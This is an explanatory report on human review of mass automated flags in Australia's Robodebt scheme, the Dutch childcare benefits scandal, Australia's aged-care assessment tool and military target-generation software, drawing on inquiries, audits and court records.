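# Human sign-off on mass algorithmic flags in Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and military target generation

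## The two welfare schemes, military target generation and the meaning of sign-off

Governments and armed forces use computer systems to pick out people and objects they may act on, from populations too large for staff to examine one by one. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt matched benefit records against tax records to find people who might owe money. The Dutch tax administration scored applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they were incorrect. Several armed forces now run software that proposes targets for attack. In each setting, the system flags many cases and a person or office is responsible for acting on them. The action is severe, whether it is a demand for money long since spent, the loss of an allowance that a family lives on, or a strike that kills. The settings are worth comparing because in all of them a person should be able to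 stop the action, but it is doubtful what that person could know and do in practice.

Robodebt, the Dutch scheme and military target generation all produce flags in volumes that strain the human check, though they do not all use artificial intelligence. Robodebt followed fixed rules, and Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was "not technically an AI system". The Dutch model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and many of the newer military systems also learn from data. When two thousand cases arrive in a week, a reviewer who can weigh only twenty has to handle the rest some other way.

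### The two schemes

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, which began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued under several versions and names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the department's successor. The department compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and told recipients to explain any gap. If they did not, it used income averaging, spreading the employer's figure evenly over fortnights, and claimed back any benefit that the averaged income seemed to rule out. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. In the Royal Commission's overview chapter, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes traced the end of the scheme to two lawsuits. The government stopped raising debts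 on averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that such figures could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government announced refunds, which went to some 381,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, a Senate committee and the Royal Commission, which ran from August 2022 to July 2023, all examined the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published findings on six individuals in March 2026.

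The Dutch scandal concerned childcare allowance, which the Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration has paid and reclaimed since 2005. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) established that when the department suspected fraud at a childcare organisation, it stopped the allowances of that organisation's parents en masse, and a single administrative error could then cost a parent the whole year's money. Parents whom the department judged grossly negligent got no personal repayment plan and risked losing their cars and homes. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ended this "all or nothing" approach in October 2019, the cabinet decided to compensate parents, and the government fell over the affair in 2021. The National Ombudsman had reported in 2017. Reports by an advisory committee and the data protection authority followed, as did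 two parliamentary inquiries, the second of which published the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), "Blind to people and justice". Compensation continues, with more than 43,000 recognised victims by March 2026 according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Litigation also continues. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about a ruling of 25 November 2026 that makes the State liable for harm to a victim's children.

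Robodebt's software calculated the debts, whereas the Dutch model selected applications for manual checks. Many of the mass stoppages of Dutch benefits resulted from the work of a special anti-fraud team, set up in 2013, that pursued parents group by group. Lessons about risk scores from the Dutch case should therefore take into account that a good part of the damage did not depend on them.

### How a military target is made

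*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which staff at several levels designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. Armed forces differ in how they divide the work, but a full cycle runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence staff collect information about an adversary, such as satellite and drone imagery, intercepted calls, location data and informants' reports.
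2. An analyst nominates a target: proposes a particular person, building or piece of equipment, and sets out in a file why it matters and what supports the identification.
3. Other staff vet the file, asking whether the intelligence is accurate and recent enough to bear the conclusion.
4. A legal adviser reviews the proposed attack. Is the target a lawful military objective, would the expected harm to civilians be excessive against the expected military advantage, and what precautions are feasible? The adviser gives an opinion and does not decide.
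5. A commander approves, rejects or postpones the strike. The more civilian harm staff expect, the more senior this commander usually has to be.
6. A crew or weapon operator carries out the strike, ideally after a last look at whether anything has changed.
7. Analysts assess the damage, which settles whether the target comes off the list or goes round again.

The commander's approval is the step that counts in law and in public debate, but commanders do not listen to the intercepts themselves. They rely on the nomination, the vetting and the legal opinion. If those steps have become less thorough, a conscientious commander may approve a bad target without any sign that something is missing.

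United States doctrine distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff build a file on the target over weeks or months, several people read it, and the strike waits for its place in a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during an operation, such as a rocket launcher that comes out of hiding. The same checks then have to fit into hours or minutes, and one officer sometimes does the work of several. An armed force can truthfully describe its deliberate process when a journalist asks about a dynamic strike, so it helps to find out which process an account concerns.

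AI decision-support systems analyse data and recommend options to a human who formally decides. They can be used at almost any step of the targeting cycle. Militaries already used computers in targeting, and Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of older tools that work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always return the same answer for the same input. The newer systems find patterns in large bodies of data, and the ones that matter most for sign-off are used early in the cycle, in intelligence and nomination. They pick out objects in drone footage, as the United States' Project Maven set out to do, or propose people and buildings as targets, as the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel reportedly do. Later in the cycle, software can estimate civilian harm or match weapons to targets.

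For targets prepared in advance, software mainly lengthens the list, because it can add targets faster than staff can vet them. Once software can detect targets in seconds during operations, the human checks become the slow step, and a commander under pressure has a reason to shorten them. Nadibaidze and colleagues are therefore wary of the word "support", because using it assumes that such a system strengthens the human role, when in many instances it seems to diminish it.

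### Flag, sign-off and nominal sign-off

A flag is a system's output that singles out a person, claim or object for action or further checking. Examples include an income discrepancy in Robodebt, a high risk score on a benefit application, and a software label marking a building as a likely command post. Sign-off is the human approval that turns a flag into a decision with effects. Nominal sign-off is approval by a person who lacks the time, information, authority or incentive to refuse.

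The border between a flag and a decision is less clear than these definitions suggest. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee used one term for software that makes the decision, software that recommends one to an official, and software that only guides the official through the relevant facts. A flag can also do harm before anyone has approved anything. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021), the Dutch authorities stopped the allowance of parents whom the system had selected and opened an investigation, leaving the parents to send in more proof.

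Dutch lawyers still disagree about whether that first step, automated risk selection, can count as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. The article restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. According to a government letter on 1848.nl, the finance ministry asked the state advocate about this in 2024, and the advocate thought it probably can, though the courts have not yet settled the article's open terms. If the advocate is right, a human check after the selection may come too late.

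### Three ways for review to fail

The simplest failure is to have no review at all. Before Robodebt, when tax and benefit records differed, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if they could not resolve the discrepancy, asked the employer for details. The predicted savings depended on removing that officer, as the overview chapter in Tasmanian Times shows. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described what remained as a set of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The obvious remedy is to restore human review, and much of the public discussion of automated government goes no further than that proposal.

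A person may also be present but see too little information to judge a flag. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs are visible while its internal workings are unknown. An official who receives only a score from such a system can examine the application from scratch, which is a real review but a slow one, or treat the score as evidence, in which case the official's approval adds nothing to it. A commander is in the same position when told that a man belongs to an armed group but not that the claim rests on a pattern in his phone contacts. Too little time has the same effect, because reviewers cannot use a file they have no time to read.

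Some reviewers know that the output is wrong but cannot do anything about it. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức, 2026) reports the Centre for Public Integrity's criticism of the tool that sets levels of home care for older people in Australia. According to the Centre, an independent research organisation, the tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct the result. Better explanations of the algorithm would not help these assessors.

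Officials can also lose the power to refuse in less obvious ways. When the Dutch parliament created the benefits system, the Council of State advised including a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, arguing in effect that the benefits office had to work mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt it. Similarly, if an officer is allowed to refuse on paper but superiors count approvals and ask about every refusal, the officer has much the same choice in practice as one forbidden to refuse.

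These failures leave different evidence. Design documents can show that the process had no human reviewer. To learn whether reviewers had information, an investigator needs to see what was on the screen or in the file. It is harder to tell whether reviewers had the power to refuse, because few refusals could mean that they were powerless or that the system was accurate. The investigator has to know what happened to the people who did refuse.

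### What kinds of evidence there are

Much therefore depends on who could compel the release of documents and the testimony of witnesses. The Robodebt Royal Commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents, and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Evidence of what officials and ministers wrote to each other, and when, is rarely better than this. Dutch parliamentary inquiries can also compel witnesses, who testify under oath and risk prosecution for perjury.

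An inquiry's remit limits what it can find. The Dutch House of Representatives told its 2020 committee to examine ministers and the highest-ranking officials. The task excluded lower-ranking officials and risk profiles that included nationality, so the committee's report is a poor guide to the people who handled the flags. The 2024 inquiry did cover risk profiles. The 2020 committee also complained that the government supplied information slowly and sometimes incompletely. Even a finding of corruption may not lead to prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six people referred to the Commission over Robodebt engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but the Commission sent neither case to prosecutors, partly because key admissions made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

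Audits and ombudsman's reports depend on what the audited body hands over. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that Robodebt's online system raised accurate debts on the information available to it, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one of the six people it investigated had intentionally misled him during his investigation. A critical audit therefore deserves more trust than a clean one, because the audited body had good reason to contest it. Audits are also narrow. The Dutch data protection authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful processing of personal data. Such a ruling is solid evidence of what went into a system, but it reveals little about how officials treated the output.

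Courts test evidence harder, but only in the cases that reach them, and the state can influence which ones do. In the first of the two lawsuits that ended Robodebt, the department recalculated the applicant's debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Members of Australia's appeals tribunal had already set aside a number of such debts on the ground that averaging proved nothing. The department corrected those cases but continued the scheme, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. Settlements can also leave evidence untested. *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, from the Human Rights Law Centre, summarises the 2021 class action settlement, in which the Commonwealth consented to court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives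 the terms of a further A$475 million that the court approved in June 2026. No trial tested the evidence in that class action. In the Netherlands, cases did reach court, but administrative judges upheld the "all or nothing" approach for years, so an authority's long run of victories in court is weak evidence that its decisions were sound.

Unlike an inquiry, an experiment can isolate the effect of a machine's advice by showing it to one group of reviewers, withholding it from another and comparing their decisions. But an inquiry examines real decisions, while participants in an experiment usually decide invented cases, with no superior asking for numbers and nobody's livelihood or life at stake. How far the results apply to a benefits office or a military headquarters is therefore a matter of judgement.

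There is seldom an inquiry to read while a war is in progress, so the inside view comes from soldiers who talk to journalists anonymously. Unlike auditors, these soldiers were present, but they do not testify under oath or face cross-examination, readers cannot check what post they held, and those who come forward may be the most troubled by what they saw. Their accounts are more credible when several people who did not confer agree on specifics, or when an official statement concedes part of the story. An army's denial needs the same caution, since it is also unsworn and comes from an interested party. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who worked from public sources, warn that without privileged access it is difficult to determine the precise role of a decision-support system in a particular use of force, and they offer their cases as indications of a trend.

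Strike investigations start with the damage rather than the decision. Outside investigators can often work out from satellite images, weapon fragments and witnesses what hit a building and who died in it. They rarely see the file that the commander saw, so even when a strike was plainly a mistake, it remains unclear whether software proposed the target and whether anyone checked it. An armed force's own investigators can see that file, but the force decides how much of their findings to publish.

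## What the Royal Commission found about human review in Robodebt

Robodebt replaced a slower procedure in which a person had to look for evidence before the department could claim a debt. Commissioner Catherine Holmes described that procedure in the overview chapter, which Tasmanian Times reprinted. The Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years and found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest gaps and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. When neither the file nor the recipient could explain the gap, the compliance officer used powers under social security law to make the employer supply exact payment details, and only then might the department claim a debt.

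Officers also averaged income under the old practice, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the averaged figure matched their real earnings. A discrepancy on its own was a reason to open a file, not proof of a debt.

Holmes listed five differences between this practice and Robodebt. The one she ranked first was that the department now treated the employer's tax figure as the primary evidence of income, and raised debts on it even when neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients had to supply any evidence to the contrary, and if they did not, the figure was averaged automatically. Staff were no longer involved in most cases. The department also went back about five years, where it had previously worked through one year's records at a time.

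### How averaging turned correct records into a debt

Australian law bases income support on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing. Tax records were less detailed. Employers reported total earnings and a period of employment, and could give the whole financial year as the period even if the job had lasted a few months.

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefit. The job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights the person earns nothing, truthfully declares nothing and lives on income support. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The department's calculation therefore includes A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefit, even though the person earned nothing in those fortnights.

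The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test. Suppose, using round numbers rather than the real Australian rates, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 then reduces the benefit by A$450, to A$150. Because the person received A$600, the apparent overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty, so the person is told to pay A$6,435 despite owing nothing.

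The yearly total and the division in this example are both correct. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the same software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight worked and found no debt. So whether a person got a demand could depend on how carefully an employer had filled in a date on a tax return years before.

Averaging also goes wrong for people whose pay varies while they are on benefit. Under the same invented test, someone who earns A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to nothing and then to A$600. Averaging treats this as A$1,000 in each fortnight, which gives an entitlement of A$150 twice, or A$300. A person who reported every dollar would seem to owe A$300 every four weeks. Such irregular pay is common among people on income support. A youth-care worker who rotated between day, afternoon and night shifts told a Senate committee that this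 pattern made accurate reporting impossible, in evidence reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022).

The department had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases, because only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots. The Commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate, according to a passage in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection made by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. The share of averaged debts was higher in operation. By the department's own count, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online phase, had averaged debts by 27 January 2017. Some of them had replied. They logged on, saw a correct yearly figure and confirmed it as the letter instructed, with no warning that the department would then spread it across the year.

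An averaged debt could be correct, as it would be for someone who earned the same pay every fortnight, and some recipients had been overpaid by some amount. The overview chapter gives no figure for Robodebt's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The department did not know the figure either, because it never investigated the discrepancies before demanding an explanation.

### What staff did in each phase

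The role of staff varied between versions of the scheme. Services Australia lists a pilot in early 2015 and four later names: the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. PAYG, or pay as you go, is the tax that employers withhold from wages. According to BTW Media, the Senate warned in its final report that the single word "Robodebt" could blur these versions. People blur them when they say that the scheme had no human in it.

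Staff handled the cases in the 2015 pilot and the manual process, but when a recipient did not respond, they relied on the tax data to raise the debt, just as the software later would. Officers no longer had to get exact figures from the employer before claiming the money, a step that had protected people before 2015.

The online phase also removed staff from the process, with software doing everything from matching data to raising debts. It began in July 2016 with a limited release, the last part of which covered about 1,000 recipients, and in September the department moved to 20,000 letters a week. To keep recipients away from staff, the designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters, and compliance officers were instructed to send recipients back to the website. The department had not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version beforehand, and nobody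 had tested the screens on users. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name did not match. Compliance officers also struggled with the system.

The department brought staff back in large numbers after the public outcry of December 2016 and January 2017, but mostly for work other than judging debts. So many people failed to get through the online process that it needed short-term and labour-hire workers to handle enquiries. It also added a manual check, discussed below, and later versions of the scheme involved staff more. None of these changes ended income averaging, which continued until November 2019.

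Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted by IDM, summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That fits the online phase well but fits the manual process badly, because a human was present there and a recipient who missed a letter could still end up with an averaged debt. The overview chapter does not record how often staff in the manual process looked further and dropped a case, so they may have spared some people. Still, the main difference between officers before 2015 and those in the manual process was that the earlier officers had to get a second source of evidence before acting.

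### Savings, volumes and the question of quotas

Ministers adopted the scheme as a savings measure. The 2015–16 budget package that included it was projected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. The underlying proposal was for 866,857 reviews covering the three financial years from 2010 to 2013, with gross savings of A$1.1 billion. Those reviews would have taken about 43 years at the old pace of 20,000 files a year, but about 43 weeks at 20,000 letters a week.

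The savings figure works out at roughly A$1,270 per review, including reviews that found no debt. Holmes thought the reasoning behind it was poor. A discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and the department was extrapolating from the 20,000 files that officers had already reviewed for each of those years. Those were the most promising files, so they had probably yielded most of the money there was to find.

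The department's decision-makers counted completed reviews and dollars saved, and the Commission found that they gave no critical thought to whether they should be running the scheme at all. Senior management applied intense pressure throughout 2016, then reported unprecedented numbers of reviews to the minister as a resounding success and left staff concerns and system faults out of the briefings.

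A processing quota is a required or expected number of cases, savings or targets per period, and it can be informal. The department as a whole had one in this sense, because the budget assumed a number of reviews and a sum of money. But neither the overview chapter nor the passages that Self Employed Australia collected contains a finding that an individual officer had to complete a set number of cases a week, or that an officer's performance rating depended on debts raised. The advocacy group chose its passages to make a case against the officials responsible, so it would have had good reason to include such a finding. The Commission documented a budget target at the top and pressure that managers passed down from it. That pressure may feel much like a personal quota to someone deciding whether to hold up a doubtful case, but the Robodebt evidence does not establish that officers approved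 debts to meet one.

The department did not get the savings it expected, because it had overestimated the number and size of the debts and the temporary staff cost money. It hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the clumsier parts of the system, but never took receipt of the critical report the firm prepared.

### Warnings from inside the department

Officials raised doubts before the scheme existed. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, objected in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing. Others told the Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some had left the public service. One former employee, whose submission Riotact (2023) printed, wrote that staff at the service centre regarded averaging as illegal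 and unfair from the first day. Submissions like this were written years later by people who knew how the scheme had turned out, and they do not show how widespread the view was in 2016.

The best evidence comes from January 2017, when a worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, spoke to a journalist. The worker, who dealt with income reviews, said that the system doubled up incomes, counted income that should not count, miscalculated what people had received and charged the penalty where it did not apply. The worker also said that instructions kept compliance officers from correcting errors. In particular, the worker said, officers "are not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that the person or the employer had already provided.

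If the worker's claim was right, officers in the online phase had files that they were ordered not to use. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after learning of the allegations, and none of his comments dealt with incorrect debts. The same day, he asked the head of the department to call him about the allegations. The official media statement dismissed the claims as incorrect. Yet the department recognised that it needed a manual check and introduced one, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff concerns were valid. This did not confirm every concern on the list, and the Commission presented the claim about forbidden checks as the worker's own.

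The Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing programmes and that managers have a way to review and answer what staff report. Neither measure would have much helped an officer whose complaint in 2017 reached the minister the same day but changed little.

### Why legal advice and the Ombudsman did not stop it

Lawyers identified the main flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit rules, advised that the law was based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging income might not be consistent with it. A policy adviser also warned then that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 the two ministers concerned received a paper stating that the proposal would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister,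 signed it on 20 February and asked for further work on the legal change.

Eleven days later, on 3 March, the draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and that the department would not change how it assessed income. It did not mention averaging. The measure was much the same, with the same 866,857 reviews, and Holmes found it not credible that anyone closely involved thought otherwise. Cabinet therefore approved the scheme without seeing that it relied on averaging, its central feature, or that there had been an objection to it.

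The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, came closest to stopping the scheme in early 2017, when he opened an investigation on his own initiative and asked whether the scheme was legal. The Department of Social Services gave him a new advice from one of its own lawyers, which said the department could act on averaged income "as a last resort" when a recipient had not supplied anything better. The advice cited no statute or case. The department did not at first hand over its 2014 advice to the contrary. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, senior officials told him the scheme had since changed to let people correct the tax figure. That was untrue, because the plan had included this from the start.

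He decided not to raise the legal question in his report, to which Department of Human Services employees contributed substantially. He examined the system's business rules and concluded that it raised accurate debts on the information available. Such an examination can catch software that departs from its rules, but Robodebt's software mostly followed them, and the mistake was in the rules themselves.

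The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, and officials answered that averaging used the best evidence available. They then dissuaded him from mentioning the issue in his 2019 report. Also in 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or asked the firm to finalise it. The Commission found that the chief counsel at the Department of Human Services did not warn executives about the weakness of the 2017 advice because she knew they did not want such a warning.

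Several people with the information and the rank to object therefore had reasons not to. A lawyer's opinion had no effect until somebody senior asked for it in final form, and the Ombudsman worked from what the departments sent him. The government changed its position only after two Federal Court cases and advice from the Solicitor-General in September 2019. The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could support a debt only with further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. The case in the worked example above would have failed that test.

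Holmes made several recommendations to address these gaps. Budget proposals should state whether they need new legislation and include the legal advice. If an agency decides not to have a draft advice finalised, it should record why within three months of receiving the draft. Heads of departments should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman.

### How many people and how much money

The refunds to some 381,000 people came to A$746 million, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and the government also wrote off debts that Holmes put at A$1.751 billion in total. Other counts of those affected are higher. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, and the Australian Greens' *Robodebt* to 453,000 affected recipients. The refund figure covers only people who had paid something back, so some of the difference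 probably comes from people whose debts the government cancelled before they paid, and from how each count defines a victim. The 381,000 figure is the most reliable because it is based on actual payments.

The Greens' page also cites the Commission for a net cost to the government of A$565 million, whereas the original package had promised A$1.7 billion. The net cost leaves out the scheme's effects on the people who received the demands. The Commission knew of a number of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide. Their deaths may have led the department to review individual cases, but not to review how it raised debts.

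### Officials and recommendations after 2023

Holmes placed her referrals of individuals for civil and criminal investigation in a sealed chapter. The public service ran its own disciplinary process, separate from the anti-corruption commission's investigation. In September 2024 it found that Renée Leon, who had headed the Department of Human Services from September 2017, had breached the Public Service Act 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice and delaying advice to the minister. She had left the service by then. Holmes had asked parliament to clarify that the Public Service Commissioner can inquire into former agency heads.

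Only two recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) deal specifically with automation. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. The second proposes a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. Neither calls for a person to approve an automated decision before it takes effect. Holmes wrote, however, in a passage that iTnews quoted, that a trustworthy system has "human agency at its centre". The closest thing to a prior human check is a recommendation that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, and hold off while the person disputes it.

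The Australian Government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 recommendations (57 by the Commission's count). On automation, it committed only to consider drafting a framework and setting up an auditing agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Consultation on the framework ended in January 2025. In July 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By November there was still no date for a draft, Tin Tức reported.

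Agencies went on automating, mostly without telling the public. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported that the Information Commissioner's office looked at 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that four disclosed doing so. Services Australia was one of the four. A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, went further in law than Robodebt's designers had by letting computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion or forming a judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that this would automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human evaluation and make them harder to review. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that Parliament passed the bill in August 2026 amid denials about automation.

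On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to set binding rules. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, and require them to assess risks and explain decisions to the people affected. The House was still considering the bill in November. Its prospects are doubtful because it comes from outside the government, which has its own framework to finish.

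### The aged-care tool

A dispute over home care for older people has tested these promises. Since November 2025 an assessor has interviewed each applicant using the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire on physical, cognitive and social needs. An algorithm then uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The government expressly removed the power to override the result, against expert advice, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* in the Hindustan Times.

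The argument for doing that is that funding is limited, assessors differ, and a common formula should give two people with the same needs the same support. An override would bring back some of the inconsistency. But this argument depends on the formula being good, and there is little evidence that it is. Its designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support a given set of answers called for, and no public study has checked whether the scores predict the care that people turn out to need. The questionnaire also combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each with its own error rate.

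The Commonwealth Ombudsman, by then Iain Anderson, found in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) lists the main points, which include the missing override and the department's failure to comply with either of the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

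The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. The 834 requests for internal review that a Senate inquiry had heard of by July do not settle that either, because people may not know why they received the level they did and the appeal is cumbersome. His finding is strong, but it concerns the process. He also learned that the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relayed the finding from The Guardian. The public argument over overrides tends to overlook this, although an override is only as reliable as the judgement of the person using it.

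The assessors are in some ways better placed than the officers in Robodebt's manual process, since they meet the applicant and gather the evidence themselves. They lack only the authority to act on it. Anderson proposed a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department noted the proposal and pointed to a narrower escalation procedure for complex cases. Anthony Albanese's government also faced pressure from the Senate to change course. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reported in late November that the Senate had passed a bill to restore professional judgement, which the lower house had not, and that a Senate committee had called for immediate changes to the law in an interim report. The government offered to let assessors refer doubtful results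 to the department for review in exceptional circumstances, starting in January 2027, but Anderson doubted that this would be enough.

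## What Dutch inquiries and audits found about officials and risk scores

Dutch benefits officials could approve or refuse a childcare allowance themselves, unlike the Australian aged-care assessors, who meet the applicant but cannot change the result. But nobody told the Dutch officials why the computer had sent them a file.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020, gives the most detailed account of the officials' position. The authority's investigators demanded information in writing four times, inspected the Benefits department's offices twice, interviewed staff and examined the systems. They had reason to be thorough, because the tax administration had told them in July 2017 that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality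 to select people for checks, and in April 2019 the department's director admitted that this was wrong, or at least incomplete.

When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister in 2021, it recorded that he had accepted the findings and disputed none of the facts, so its description of the system is solid evidence. But the regulator was investigating the use of nationality, so it did not report the model's precision.

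### How the model selected applications

The Dutch state pays childcare allowance in advance to about 583,000 households. The department had to start paying within eight weeks, usually before anyone could check the claim, and settled the final amount after the year ended. An overpayment caused by an error in an application could therefore grow for months before the department asked for the money back. According to its director, the department used the risk classification model to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments.

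When a parent applied or reported a change, software calculated the allowance and prepared a draft decision. Each month, the model scored that month's applications and held some of them back. The software then turned the remaining drafts into formal decisions and scheduled the payments. For most applications, no official looked at the file.

The department trained the model on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard of a few dozen indicators and the points that each one earned. The indicators included the distance between the home and the childcare, the number of children, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The points added up to a risk score between 0 and 1, which rose the more an application resembled the incorrect examples. An applicant had to score on several indicators to get a high total.

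Department staff called the model self-learning. The documents suggest this meant that the department added new examples and retrained the model from time to time, which added some indicators and removed others. The regulator obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019, and each seems to have applied until the next one replaced it. Amnesty International instead takes "self-learning" to mean that the model could change how it worked without programmers making the changes.

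A model trained this way can reproduce the department's past choices about whom to check. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 100 incorrect applications, and officials check 300 people in the first group and 100 in the second. They will find about 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If the department then treats every unchecked application as correct, the first group appears three times as risky, although the true error rates are equal. Training the model only on checked applications gives an error rate of 10 per cent for both groups, which removes this particular distortion. The regulator did not establish which method the department used. However, the minister told it that the model included the citizenship indicator because of what earlier checks had found, so earlier choices about whom to check at least shaped the design.

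Officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores for a manual check. But the department told the National Ombudsman that, in principle, officials checked everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below it. The two descriptions agree only if fewer than 100 applications at a time scored above 0.8.

### Citizenship as an indicator

The regulator reproduced only the nationality line of the May 2018 scorecard. That line assigned 8 points to one value, as well as to missing and unknown nationalities, and minus 1 to the other value. The 8 points presumably applied to non-citizens, because the director confirmed that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score. How much the nine-point gap mattered depends on the points assigned to the other indicators. The director said that citizenship could not produce a high score by itself.

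The nationality indicator was a poor match for the law. Citizens of other EU countries are entitled to the allowance once they register with a Dutch municipality, if they meet the other conditions, and most other foreigners need a valid residence permit. The model considered neither registration nor residence permits, so a German who was registered in Utrecht and fully entitled got the same extra points as a person with no right to be in the country. The regulator found this use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory because the department could have built an indicator from the actual conditions. The model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch.

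The department said it had used the indicator since 2013, though its documents only go back to March 2016. The indicator was removed in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. No lawyer or regulator had required its removal by then.

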